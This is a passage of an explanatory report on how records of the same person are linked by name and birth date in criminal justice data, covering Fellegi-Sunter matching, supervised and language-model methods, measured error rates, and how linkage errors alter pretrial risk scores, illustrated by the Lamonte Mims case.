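| Only the birth date differs | 8.40 | 0.0003 |

The last row seems absurd because a single mistyped digit in the birth date would nearly rule out a match. This happens because the comparison counts any difference as full disagreement. To reduce the problem, programs give near-agreement its own m and u. If surnames one letter apart occur in 4% of same-person pairs and 0.1% of other pairs, "Reyez" gets a weight of +5.32, and the match probability is about 0.97 when the other fields agree.

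Sharing a very rare surname is stronger evidence that two records match than sharing "Garcia", and many programs therefore use a smaller u for rare names. The prior odds also depend on the size of the file. In a file of ten million people they are ten times lower, and the same full agreement on all four fields gives a match probability of only 0.87.

### When the fields are not independent

Adding up the weights is correct only if the fields are independent. Among records of one person, an error in the first name must not make an error in the birth date more likely, and among records of different people, a chance agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely. These conditions often fail, because someone who gives the police a false name probably gives a false birth date as well. The model then counts one lie as two separate pieces of evidence against a match.

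Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, checked summed identifier weights against English hospital records whose true matches they knew from patients' health service numbers. For pairs that agreed on postcode but not on birth date or sex, the weights summed to 5.3, which favors a match about 40 to 1. When they instead calculated one weight from how often that whole combination occurred among true matches and among non-matches, it was −0.5, which slightly favors two different people. The ranking of the combinations did not change, so summing the weights would not affect a system that only ranks pairs, but treating the total as a probability would be misleading.

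They also calculated weights separately by age, sex and ethnic group, because data quality differed between groups. Infants' records often lacked a postcode, for example, so a missing postcode should count less against an infant's match. In a simulation with the rate of false matches held at 1%, these weights raised the share of true matches found from 79% to 97%.

A criminal records office could do something similar with surnames. If m for women's surnames were 0.75 instead of 0.90, Reyes's match probability after her marriage would rise from 0.07 to 0.15, which is still too low to link her. Agreement on another field, such as her middle name, address or driver's license number, would help more. If such agreement were 125 times as likely between two records of the same person as between records of two different people, the probability would rise from 0.07 to 0.90.

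### Setting the threshold

The program then links records whose match score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Assumpcao advises courts to decide in advance how much error they can accept and to have someone check a random sample of the links by hand.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two thresholds. It links pairs of records that score above the upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review. They proved that, for any chosen limits on false links and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review. *Mainzelliste* describes a patient-matching system of the same name that has a similar arrangement in daily use. The system marks each pair as a match, a tentative match or a non-match, and an authorized person usually decides the tentative ones.

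Human review is valuable because match scores rank some pairs of records in the wrong order. Twin sisters normally share a surname, birth date and sex, and differ in first name. In the invented example, their records get a match probability of 0.10, higher than the 0.07 for Reyes's records from before and after her marriage. Any threshold low enough to link Reyes's two records would also merge the twins' records. A reviewer could look for a marriage certificate or compare booking photographs.

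The right threshold also depends on how the links will be used. A researcher estimating an average rearrest rate can tolerate some false matches if missed matches roughly offset them. That offset does not help an individual defendant, because a false match may put a stranger's conviction into the history that a judge sees. This is a reason for courts to set the upper threshold higher than researchers do, even though more true matches will then be missed or need review.

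### From pairs to persons

So far the program has only a list of linked pairs, but one person may have twenty records. The standard way to group a person's records is transitive closure, or chaining. If record A links to B and B links to C, the program assigns all three to one person, even if A and C don't look alike.

Suppose Dana Reyes has a brother, Daniel, at the same address. An officer writes Daniel a citation as "D. Reyes" and leaves out the birth date and sex. The citation scores just above the threshold with Daniel's jail record and, wrongly, with Dana's. The two jail records have different first names, birth dates and sexes, so the program would never link them directly, but chaining merges them through the citation. If each sibling has ten records, this one wrong link creates 100 wrong pairings and gives each of them a history of twenty records.

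Larger files make chance links between different people's records more likely. Doubling the number of people roughly doubles the number of true matches but quadruples the number of record pairs that could be linked by chance.

Lauren and colleagues tested methods that use the whole pattern of links. Two of these, Louvain and Leiden, start with every record in its own group, then move records between groups as long as this makes the links denser inside the groups and sparser between them. They usually separate two tight clusters joined by a single link, like the Reyes siblings' records. In a third method, label propagation, each record repeatedly takes on the label most common among the records it links to.

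The researchers measured how much of the avoidable error each method removed compared with chaining, excluding matches already lost in blocking. The best method removed 66% of it in an artificial file of 50,000 records and 37% in 6.9 million South African HIV laboratory records. Most of the gain came from recovering missed matches, because the new methods can accept a middling link if the surrounding links support it. They reduced false matches only slightly.

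Grouping methods such as Leiden and label propagation make some choices at random, so a second run on the same data can give different groups. Across five runs, about 99% of Leiden's groups stayed the same, compared with 95% for label propagation. A person's criminal history could therefore change between runs even though no agency had added anything to it. Lauren and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so that repeated runs give the same result. Fixing the seed does not make the borderline groups any more certain.

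### Where the weights come from

The values of m and u were given in the invented example, but in practice someone has to estimate them. How hard that is depends on whether there is ground truth, meaning pairs of records already known, for instance from fingerprints, to belong to the same person or to different people.

Without ground truth, u is the easier number to estimate. Almost any two records picked at random belong to different people, so the share of random pairs that agree on a field is close to its u. For m, programs such as fastLink use a procedure called expectation-maximization, or EM:

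1. The program starts with guesses for m and u and uses them to calculate a match probability for every pair.
2. It treats a pair with probability 0.8 as eight-tenths of a match and two-tenths of a non-match. On this basis it recalculates how often each field agrees among matches, which gives a new m, and among non-matches, which gives a new u.
3. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

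EM works because records of the same person tend to agree on many fields, while records of different people agree on few. The procedure finds two groups of pairs that differ in this way, but they are not guaranteed to be the true matches and non-matches. In Dasanaike's simulation, when half of the altered records had a new surname and every available field was used, fastLink required agreement on all the fields and linked none of the altered records. People who had changed their names, as Reyes did when she married, would not have been linked to their earlier records.

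Supervised learning trains a model on many pairs of records already known to be matches or non-matches. The model learns which combinations of agreement and disagreement go with each. It can pick up patterns that a simple sum of weights misses, for example that a changed surname is weaker evidence against a match for women than for men. Name Match uses this approach. A criminal justice agency can get training pairs from people it has fingerprinted more than once, although these people may not resemble those who received only citations.

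A supervised model can also use information other than a person's name and birth date. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Combat Missingness and Error in Data* (Phillips, Witowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for linking clients of a family service whose details were missing or wrong. The model used 15 variables about each candidate, drawn from the candidate's links to related services, and predicted from the most similar known cases whether the candidate was a client. It was right 88.5% of the time. In a justice setting, a shared case number or probation office might serve the same purpose, though the model could then link different people because they have the same social contacts.

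### Asking a person about the right pairs

Many agencies have no record pairs already labeled as matches or non-matches, and labeling thousands of random pairs by hand would waste time because nearly all are obvious non-matches. Active learning reduces the work by selecting the pairs whose labels would most improve the program's predictions. The free tool dedupe shows a reviewer one pair at a time, and the reviewer answers "match", "non-match" or "unknown". After each answer, the program updates its predictions and chooses the next pair.

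When selecting pairs for the user to review, dedupe gives priority to those on which its blocking rules and scoring model disagree. It starts with pairs that the rules would separate but the model scores as probable matches. If the user confirms a match, this shows that the blocking rules are too strict. It then presents pairs that share a block but have a low score. Dedupe learns the blocking rules from the same answers, so the user does not have to choose them.

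Tahamont and colleagues tested how many record pairs a person must label for dedupe to work well. They linked lists of 1,000 people to files of 5,000, 50,000 and 200,000 Oregon court records, and made the task hard by ensuring that half of the true matches did not agree exactly on name and birth date. The gains leveled off at around 200 labels, which might take an afternoon to produce. At that point dedupe made clearly fewer errors than fastLink, which had no labels. On the two smaller files, it also did about as well as Name Match, which had all the available ground truth. On the largest file, Name Match often still did better.

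These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the court's person numbers to label the pairs. A human reviewer would mislabel some, especially the difficult pairs that dedupe tends to show.

The results also depended on changing one of dedupe's settings. By default, dedupe selects the pairs for a person to label from a pool of only 1,500. In a large file, a pool that small contains few informative pairs, and with the file of 200,000 records, dedupe still missed most of the true matches even after 1,000 correct labels. Enlarging the pool to 150,000 pairs solved the problem. An office that kept the default might never notice the missed matches, because the links dedupe did make were still mostly right.

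### What language models add

Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, so they can use information that letter-by-letter comparison lacks, such as that Tony is short for Anthony. Some matching systems use a model to predict directly whether two records describe the same person. Others use smaller models to turn each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that records with similar meanings get similar numbers.

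EnsembleLink is a free program that matches records using embeddings. For each record, it collects the closest candidates by embedding and by shared letter sequences, then uses other models to score this short list. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026), the first paper about the program, matched California political candidates to voter records. The program found the right voter 99% of the time, compared with 23% for fastLink. Requiring a similar surname before any comparison lowered the program's accuracy to 96%, another case of blocking excluding true matches.

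That comparison was uneven because the programs had only names, and the Fellegi-Sunter model's strength is combining several fields. Dasanaike's later paper (October 2026) added birth year. It searched a file of one million records for 2,000 North Carolina voters who had moved, then repeated the test after removing the right record for one voter in five. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of links that are correct with the share of true matches found, on a scale up to 100. It includes fuzzylink, a tool that has a commercial language model label selected pairs and learns from the labels.

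| Program | Uses language models? | F1, everyone on file | F1, one in five not on file | Absent voters linked to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleLink | Yes, on the user's computer | 97.5 | 96.1 | 6.5% |
| Splink | No | 97.4 | 95.3 | 8.8% |
| fuzzylink | Yes, through a provider | 97.1 | 96.9 | 1.0% |
| fastLink | No | 96.7 | 95.6 | 1.8% |

With a birth year available, the large advantage disappears. The last column probably matters most to a court, because many people who come before it have no earlier record, and a program that links them anyway gives them someone else's record. EnsembleLink made this error more than three times as often as fastLink. The table's cutoffs also came from labeled examples. With a standard cutoff that needs no labels, EnsembleLink's score in the harder test fell to 89.2, below fastLink's 95.1.

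In Dasanaike's simulation, fastLink and Splink did four to six points better than EnsembleLink on nicknames, presumably because the surname and birth year made up for the unfamiliar first name. EnsembleLink did much better when names were in a different order or another script, such as Cyrillic. When it failed on the North Carolina voters, it had nearly always put the right person on its short list but ranked someone else higher.

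Other comparisons are also mixed. *ICE-ID* (2025), a benchmark of historical census records, found that a simple reasoning system called NARS was competitive with other standard approaches. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) found a much clearer advantage for language models, which produced 92% fewer false alarms and caught 11% more true matches than the best conventional method when checking names against a US sanctions list. But the test covered organizations and street addresses, not individuals' names, and another language model had written the near-miss examples. None of these papers tested arrest or court records, where false names and hurried data entry may be more common than in a voter file.

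### Cost, speed and privacy

The language models in Allen and Hatfield's test were more than 10,000 times slower than the conventional methods. That is too slow for billions of pairs, so a language model has to be run after blocking, and preferably after a faster method has handled the easy cases. Allen and Hatfield tried this and cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

Cost is less of an obstacle if the model sees only selected pairs. Dasanaike spent about $245 on fuzzylink's calls to a commercial model across all the tests in the October paper, including $2 for the test on North Carolina voters. Showing a model several records at once also saves money. In *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), having a model sort nine records at a time into groups cost 3 to 22 times less than asking about pairs. EnsembleLink has no per-call fees,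 and it matched 1,000 voters against a million records in about ten minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

*LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025), a proposal for national statistics offices, keeps the probabilistic model and uses a language model only on ambiguous pairs, updating the match probability with its answer. Suppose a language model is ten times as likely to answer "same person" for a true match as for a false one. A "yes" for Reyes after her marriage would raise her match probability from 0.07 to about 0.42, enough to send the pair to a reviewer but not to link it. That figure may be too high, because the language model uses the same names and dates that the weights are already based on, so its answer is not fully independent evidence.

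Criminal records are sensitive, and fuzzylink sends the text of the records in its queries to an outside company. Dasanaike advises users to check that their data agreements permit this. EnsembleLink, fastLink and Splink avoid the problem by running entirely on the user's machine.

Another precaution is to give the model less personal data. *Household Movement Detection in Mixed-Format Occupancy Data Using LLM-Based Entity Resolution* (2026) removes Social Security numbers and birth dates from the input to its small language model but keeps names and addresses. Removing the birth date would take away much of the evidence for matching people if no other step used it. In the invented example, the birth date supplies about half of the total weight. Without it, two records that agree on surname, first name and sex have a match probability of less than 1%.

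## How often matching fails

Measuring how often matching fails requires searching for the same people twice, once with the method being tested and once with a method that gives the right answer. Fingerprints are the most reliable way to get that answer. But *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) points out that agencies that use fingerprints often overwrite a wrong name or birth date with the right one. These corrections erase the examples of errors that a test needs.

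### Name searches checked against fingerprints

A 1996 law let public housing authorities ask the police for criminal record checks on tenants and applicants. The Justice Department allowed the police to search by name, although FBI policy normally required fingerprints for checks outside criminal justice. Attorney General Janet Reno promised to find out how well name searches worked and set up a task force. SEARCH's *Interstate Identification Index Name Check Efficacy* (1999) reports the results.

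The housing authorities supplied only 323 usable cases, too few to support any finding. The results come instead from 93,274 people who applied for jobs or licenses in Florida between October 1998 and January 1999. State staff searched the Interstate Identification Index for each applicant by name, birth date, sex and race. The FBI then searched its files by fingerprint for nearly all of them, regardless of the name check's result.

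| | Fingerprints showed a record | Fingerprints showed none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name check found a possible record | 9,421 | 4,562 | 13,983 |
| Name check found nothing | 1,252 | 78,039 | 79,291 |
| Total | 10,673 | 82,601 | 93,274 |

The name check missed 1,252 of the 10,673 people with records, or 11.7%. It also flagged 4,562 of the 82,601 people without records, or 5.5%. Because most applicants had no record, even that 5.5% error rate meant that about a third of all flags were wrong.

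The 11.7% miss rate includes people whom no name search of the index could have found. About a third of the missed people were not in the index, because the FBI still kept some 5 million older histories outside it. Excluding these people lowers the rate to about 8%.

Another choice probably made the rate too low. Florida searched its own files first, and it did not send an applicant's prints to the FBI if a name search and a fingerprint comparison both identified the applicant there. This happened in an estimated 4,859 cases, and SEARCH assumed that the national name check would have found all of these people. The name check missed 21.5% of the other 5,814 people with records, though they were presumably harder to find, since the state search had already picked out the easier cases.

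Some of the successes were also accidental. In at least 69 cases, the name check returned a stranger's record, but the study counted it as a correct hit because the applicant happened to have a record too.

The name check missed more than half of the people when neither the surname nor the birth date exactly matched the FBI's record. Even when both matched, it missed about 10%, which the researchers attributed to the gaps in the index. That figure was almost 20% for applicants over 50, who were more likely to have only an old paper record.

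Florida's clerks looked at the possible records for 9,124 applicants and decided in 4,751 cases that the record belonged to someone else. They were right 95% of the time. If the state had followed their judgment, the number of people wrongly flagged would have fallen from 4,562 to 110, but the state would have missed records that belonged to 230 applicants.

The study treated fingerprint searches as free of errors. SEARCH itself reports an accuracy of 94% to 98% for the older automated systems and up to 99.5% for the newest ones at the time. A few of the people counted as wrongly flagged may therefore have had records that the fingerprint search missed.

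These results are more than 25 years old, and the index has grown from about 29 million people to 104.3 million records, so there are now many more people with similar names who could be confused in a search. Job applicants also differ from people under arrest. The Floridians applied for jobs that required a fingerprint check, and most of the task force believed that such checks discourage people with records from applying. People under arrest don't choose to be checked and may have more to gain from a false name. SEARCH recounts a 1998 *New York Times* report about a fugitive parolee whom New York police arrested and then released because the false name he gave led to no record. He later shot and killed an officer sent to arrest him. The department then began requiring a fingerprint search before release.

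How often people give false names seems to depend on what they stand to lose. In a national sample from 1997, the FBI found that 11.7% of applicants with criminal records had given a name different enough to suggest deceit. The share was 17% among people applying to the immigration service and 5% among those applying for firearms permits or dealers' licenses.

A later version of *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2022) compared several kinds of matching software rather than repeating the FBI name check. It used records of criminal defendants in Harris County, which includes Houston, from 1980 to 2017, and of Texas state prisoners from 1978 to 2014. Both files kept the names and birth dates as staff first entered them, along with a number based on fingerprints. Together they held about 2.8 million combinations of name and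 birth date.

The researchers trained each program on the same one million pairs of records and tested it on the rest. The table shows four of the nine methods. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees to classify each pair.

| Method | True matches found | Links that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 76% | 93% |
| Naive Bayes, simplest version | 72% | 90% |
| Neural network | 88% | 92% |
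| Random forest with demographic details | 89% | 93% |

Naive Bayes treats the fields as independent, as the basic Fellegi-Sunter model does, and here it did worse than a fixed rule on both measures. The random forest did best but still missed 11% of the true matches.

That 11% probably overstates how much of a typical history would go missing. The files listed each combination of name and birth date only once, so the test left out bookings with identical details, which are the easiest to match. The test probably also missed some false matches, because two people with the same full name and birth date would not appear as a pair either.

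In the Texas data, blocking also excluded some true matches before any program could compare them. The best single blocking rule, which required the same birth date and a similar-sounding first name, kept 82% of the true matches. Ten rules together kept 95.2%, which still left out 32,211 true matches.

### Court records that disagree with each other

Oregon's courts give defendants a person number, which provides a different kind of ground truth. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020), in *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?*, used it to simulate the common research task of finding which people on a short list appear in a large justice database. They drew lists of 500 to 3,000 people from charges filed between 1990 and 2012, then searched for them in separate files of 10,000 to 1,000,000 records. Between 10% and 50% of the people on a list had a record in the file being searched.

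The researchers also controlled how messy the data were by setting the share of true matches in which the name or birth date differed between records. Exact matching needs no training. The active learning program was dedupe, and the supervised program had many known matches to train on. The table gives averages over all the list and file sizes.

| True matches that disagree somewhere | Missed by exact matching | Missed by active learning | Missed by supervised learning |
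|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 17.8% | 11.4% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 21.9% | 14.7% |

The exact-matching column follows from the rule itself, since a rule that demands full agreement must miss every match that lacks it. The simulation measured how many of those matches the other methods recover. In the messiest data, supervised learning recovered nearly two-thirds of them and active learning a little under half. False matches were rare. Active learning wrongly linked at most 0.6% of the people who had no record, and supervised learning 0.2%.

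The bottom row is probably closest to Oregon's real files. Tahamont and colleagues (2023) found that about 40% of the records that share a person number disagree on name or birth date.

These error rates probably understate how often matching fails when the goal is a complete criminal history. Before the test, the researchers dropped records that had the same details but different person numbers, because they could not tell whether these belonged to two people or to one person with two numbers. This cut the data from 3 million records to 2.6 million and removed the cases in which a search by name is most likely to pick the wrong person.

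The scoring was also lenient. A person on the list counted as found if the program linked them to any record in the file. If Dana Reyes had five earlier cases, she counted as found even if the program linked her to only one of them, or only to a stranger's case, because she did have a record. That is reasonable for a study that only needs to know whether someone was arrested again. But a risk score depends on which events the search finds and how many, so it could be wrong for many people whom this test counted as successes.

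The person number may also contain mistakes. If court staff once gave a defendant a second number because of a new surname, the test would treat the two sets of records as two people and count a program's failure to link them as correct.

In the harder 2023 test, dedupe did well with about 200 labels only after the researchers enlarged its pool of candidate pairs. With the default pool and 1,000 correct labels, the lowest total error (the missed-match rate plus the false-match rate) was 33% on a file of 50,000 records and 54% on a file of 200,000.

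With the larger pool, 80 labels were usually enough for dedupe to perform as well on the two smaller files as a program that had all the ground truth. Forty labels were too few, and with that number dedupe rarely beat fastLink, which used no labels, on files of 50,000 records or more. Dedupe's website says users should rarely need more than 50 matches and 50 non-matches. With that many labels, dedupe would have beaten fastLink on the largest file, but more labels would probably have improved its results further. The researchers expect the number of labels needed to grow with the size of the file, and a state repository has millions of people on file.

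### Histories that companies assemble by name

Employers and landlords often buy criminal histories from private companies, which generally have to match records without fingerprints. Pretrial assessors do not score defendants from these reports, but the reports show what can happen when someone builds whole histories from names and birth dates.

In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University and Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland compared three criminal histories for each of 101 people in New Jersey. These came from the official state record, which is tied to fingerprints, a federally regulated background check company, and an unregulated "people search" service. All the participants had faced at least one criminal charge, and legal aid organizations had referred them to the study. The researchers also interviewed them about their records, partly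 to fill in outcomes missing from the state record.

They counted errors charge by charge. A false negative was a charge on the state record that a private report left out, and a false positive was a charge on a private report that was not on the state record. The counts in the table come from Accurso's article about the study, *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, and the 42% is calculated from them.

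| | Regulated company | People-search service |
|---|---|---|
| Charges on the state records | 1,323 | 1,323 |
| State charges that the reports left out | 672 (50.8%) | 1,065 (80.5%) |
| Reported charges that the state records lacked | 472 | 715 |
| Share of all reported charges that the state records lacked | 42% | 73.5% |

The private reports showed no charges for 24 of the 101 people. They omitted at least one charge for about 90% of the participants, according to Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, and for at least half they listed a charge that was not on the person's state record.

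Matching by name can explain why the same reports left out some charges and wrongly included others. A misspelled surname hides a person's own charges, while a shared name or alias brings in someone else's. Loosening the matching rule reduces the first error but increases the second, and tightening it does the reverse. Both error rates can be high, especially when a company combines records from many courts that write down different details.

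One man's state record listed two drug charges, from 1986 and 1991. The regulated company reported 78 more charges, including convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. He appears to be the participant Stewart described to Maryland Today, who had once used an alias similar to one used by a different man who had a long record. Another participant lost a job over a conviction for assaulting a police officer in another state. The conviction belonged to a man with the same name and birthday, and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers matched. Most matching programs would accept that much agreement as a match.

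The totals depend heavily on a few such people. The 78 extra charges alone make up about a sixth of the regulated company's 472, so the average number of false charges per person is a poor measure of how many a typical participant has.

Not every discrepancy is a matching error. If a company never obtained a court's data, no matching rule could have found the charge. If a company keeps a charge that a court has since expunged, its report includes a charge missing from the state record, even though the company matched it to the right person. A real charge from another state would also be missing from New Jersey's record, although the interviews may have caught some of these. Gaps in the state record matter less here than elsewhere, because New Jersey has outcomes for 96% of its recent arrests.

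Matching events by date can also produce errors. *Multi-level Analyses of Accuracy and Error in Digital Criminal Record Data* (Lageson, 2022) describes a larger dataset, apparently from the same project, on 178 people in New Jersey and Minnesota. Research assistants identified each event by the date on which an arrest or charge first appeared, then looked for it in other sources, including court websites, background checks and mugshot galleries. If a company listed a real charge under a different date, the assistants could have counted it as one missing event and one invented event. The state records contained 4,874 events, and the other sources added 3,368 that had not come from a state record. Lageson attributes these mostly to companies mismatching or misunderstanding data they process in bulk.

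The people in the New Jersey study may have had more errors in their records than most, since some probably went to legal aid because of a problem with a background check. The study also cannot show how often people with no record are given someone else's, because everyone in it had been charged.

### Why agencies rarely know their own error rate

While planning the Florida study, the researchers asked the states' criminal history repositories whether they had done a similar study. According to SEARCH, only Georgia reported one that was even remotely related, and not everyone in it had received both a name check and a fingerprint search.

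Agencies match records by name when they have no fingerprints or shared ID number, so they usually have nothing to check the matches against. The match rate is often used to measure quality because agencies can easily count how many records they linked. Tahamont and colleagues (2020) explain why this measure fails when some people have no record to find.

Suppose a county searches for the earlier records of 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom have one. Program A finds 240 of the 300 and links nobody else to a record. Program B finds only 200 and links 100 defendants who have no earlier record to a stranger's.

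| Invented example | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| People linked correctly | 240 | 200 |
| People with a record whom the program missed | 60 | 100 |
| People without a record whom the program linked | 0 | 100 |
| Match rate | 24% | 30% |

Program B is worse in every respect, but it has the higher match rate, which equals the true share of people with records, 30%. The county does not know the true share, so it cannot tell whether 24% is too low or 30% is too high. Past figures are only a rough guide because the defendants change from year to year.

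A match rate is more useful when every record should have a match. Court outcomes normally follow an arrest, so Utah's failure to match 74% of them to one clearly indicates a problem with the matching or the arrest records. When a search for a person's earlier contacts finds nothing, there may be no error, because the person may be facing a first charge.

Agencies can instead have people check a sample of pairs. This is the main way Statistics Canada estimates accuracy, according to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024). The agency typically groups the pairs by match weight first. Grouping matters because missed matches are extremely rare among the pairs that a program leaves unlinked. The Texas files contained about 670,000 true matches among 2 trillion possible pairs. If a program missed 11% of them, a reviewer picking unlinked pairs at random would find about one missed match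 in every 27 million pairs. Checking pairs just below the threshold is far quicker, but it misses matches that scored very low or that blocking had already ruled out.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they miss true matches more often than they accept false ones. Gross and Mueller-Smith had three research assistants label 5,000 pairs from the Texas files. A program trained on those labels found 77% of the true matches, compared with 84% when it was trained on 5,000 pairs with fingerprint-based labels. In the 2021 draft, Gross and Mueller-Smith explain that reviewers are too cautious because they rely more on similar names than on similar birth dates. An agency that used such reviewers to audit its system would count some missed matches as correct decisions and so underestimate its missed-match rate.

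Some errors can be found without a reviewer. Nobody can be in two state prisons on the same day, so Gross and Mueller-Smith ran their program on about 333,000 people who were in prison in different states on July 1, 2017. It compared 463,969 pairs and linked 2,001 of them, or 0.4%, all presumably wrong. Many agencies could easily run a similar test, for instance on overlapping jail stays, but it can detect only false matches.

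Researchers can estimate how often a program misses matches by adding errors to records and checking whether the program still finds them. Gross and Mueller-Smith added spelling, scanning and keyboard errors to records in a federal file of deaths, and the same program found 93% of the altered records. The test did not measure how well the program handles aliases or new surnames.

Statistical models can also estimate linkage accuracy. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) does this from the number of links that each record receives. In the simplest case, each person appears at most once in each of two lists, so a record with two links must have at least one false link, and an unexpectedly large number of records with no link suggests missed matches. A court file can list the same defendant in several cases. Those cases would first have to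 be grouped together, and the accuracy of that grouping is already in doubt.

An agency that has fingerprints for some people can use those people to test its name matching. It would hide the SIDs of people arrested more than once, search for them by name and count how many it finds. As with training pairs, though, these people may not resemble those who received only citations, for whom the agency depends most on names. Lauren and colleagues had ground truth for only 15% of their South African HIV records and had to correct their estimates because those records were not representative.

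## What matching errors do to a risk score

Suppose a defendant has k past events and a search finds each with probability r. On average the search finds k × r events, and it finds all of them with probability r^k. With three past arrests and r = 0.85, a value within the range Gross and Mueller-Smith measured in Texas, the search finds 2.55 arrests on average and returns the complete history only 61% of the time.

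The harm from missed arrests depends on how the score uses a person's history. A count of past arrests is wrong if the search misses any of them, as it does for 39% of people with three arrests and 80% of people with ten. A yes-or-no factor, such as whether the person has any past arrest, is wrong only if the search misses every arrest. The chance of that is 15% for someone with one arrest and 0.15³, or 0.3%, for someone with three. Longer histories therefore make errors more likely in a model that uses counts but less likely in a table of yes-or-no factors.

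These figures assume that each record is missed independently of the others. In practice, one cause often hides several records at once. If someone was booked three times under an alias, the matching program may link those bookings to each other and treat them as a second person's history. The table compares independent misses with the extreme case, in which 15% of people have their whole history under an alias that the search never finds.

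| Arrests found, out of three | Each arrest missed separately | Whole history hidden at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.4% | 85% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.3% | 15% |
| Average number found | 2.55 | 2.55 |

Linkage recall is 85% in both columns, but more than 40 times as many people look like first-time defendants with the alias. Real files probably fall between the two, since a typing error may hide one court case while a new surname splits a history in two. An agency that knows only its average recall can't tell which column its own files are closer to.

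False matches also come in blocks, as in the case of the New Jersey man with 78 extra charges.

### One defendant, three sets of scores

Suppose police in Dallas County arrest Dana Reyes, who is 26, for an assault that the county classes as violent. Suppose also that a judge had revoked her probation for the theft and ordered 30 days in jail. The scoring manual of Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research counts jail after a revocation as a prior sentence to incarceration if a judge imposed at least 14 days in a single sentence. Reyes also has an open shoplifting charge. She missed one hearing in that case last year, and the court then issued a warrant.

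The table applies the PSA's published points and conversion scales to three versions of her record. In the middle column, the theft conviction and the jail sentence never reached the assessor. In the last column, the assessor searched only under her married name and found nothing.

| | Full history | Conviction and jail sentence lost | All earlier records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 4 points, score 4 | 3 points, score 4 | 0 points, score 1 |
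| New arrest | 7 points, score 5 | 4 points, score 3 | 0 points, score 1 |
| New violent arrest | 4 points, violence flag | 3 points, no flag | 2 points, no flag |

Losing the conviction takes one point off the total for failure to appear, but the score stays at 4 because totals of three and four both convert to 4. It also takes one point off the total for a new violent arrest, which is enough to remove the violence flag. The new-arrest score drops by two steps. The effect of a lost record on a score therefore depends heavily on how close the person was to a threshold. Someone with the maximum of 13 points for a new arrest could lose any four and still score 6.

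A false match can raise the score instead. If Reyes had no history and the assessor attributed to her a stranger's misdemeanor conviction with a 30-day jail sentence, her new-arrest score would rise from 1 to 3.

A missed match can occasionally raise a score too. The manual describes a person with two recorded birth dates, one making them 21 and the other 31, and an adult arrest record that spans ten years. It tells the assessor to use the older age, because a 21-year-old can't have ten years of adult arrests. If the search misses the earlier arrests, nothing contradicts the younger age, and the person gets two points toward the new-arrest score for being 22 or younger.

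### The Lamonte Mims case

San Francisco adopted the PSA in May 2016, along with a local policy for converting its scores into release recommendations, according to California Policy Lab's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*. The following year, a wrong answer on one assessment made national news.

On July 4, 2017, police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, for gun possession. A week later Judge Sharon Reardon followed the risk assessment's recommendation and released him to a program with regular check-ins, as NPR reported in WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). On July 16, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and Decuir shot and killed him. Both are serving life without parole for first-degree murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and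 Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

ABC7 News traced the error to question 9 on the form, which asks about a prior sentence to incarceration and was marked "no." After a felony burglary conviction in San Mateo County, Mims had broken the terms of his probation and spent three months in jail, the same kind of sentence as in the invented Reyes example. NPR instead connected three months in jail with an arrest for car break-ins at Twin Peaks, so the reports don't fully agree on where the sentence came from.

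Mims received a six and should have received two more points, according to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*. The extra points would have changed the recommendation from release with conditions to no release. The six was presumably the new-arrest total, because question 9 counts only toward that total and the final score cannot go above 6. On the scale published in 2020, six points convert to a score of 4 and eight points to a 5, which may be why a friend of French's described the mistake to ABC7 News as a "one point error".

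Two explanations of the wrong answer have circulated. Under the first, the assessor had the right record but misread it. Nancy Rubin, who led the nonprofit that prepared the assessments, told NPR that staff had entered incorrect data and miscalculated the number of days Mims had spent in jail. In a letter to the head of the court, she promised to retrain them on "the various ways sentences to jail may appear on RAP sheets", which are printouts of a person's criminal history.

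Years later, *Justice Is Finally Served for Ed French*, in The Voice of San Francisco, reported that the San Mateo jail time was left out because the counties using the tool could not exchange information. If so, the omission was a failure to share or link records. The article quotes French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, as saying that the counties were not sharing information, but it cites no document.

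Other evidence from the time does little to show which of the two accounts is right. NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect 5 Days Before Twin Peaks* cites unnamed sources who said that earlier custody records had been left out, which is consistent with both. The court declined to comment to NPR. KTVU quoted a hearing transcript in which the prosecutor told the judge that the assessment appeared to take account of everything in the prosecution's file. No one seems to have compared the assessment with the rap sheet, which Rubin said was in the same packet.

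Rubin's explanation is more credible. Rubin was responsible for the assessments, gave the explanation within weeks, and blamed subordinates when faulty data sharing would have been a convenient excuse. Retraining people to read rap sheets would also make little sense if the sentence had not been on one. The Mims case was therefore most likely a scoring mistake. Better matching software would not have prevented it, but having a second person check the form against the rap sheet might have.

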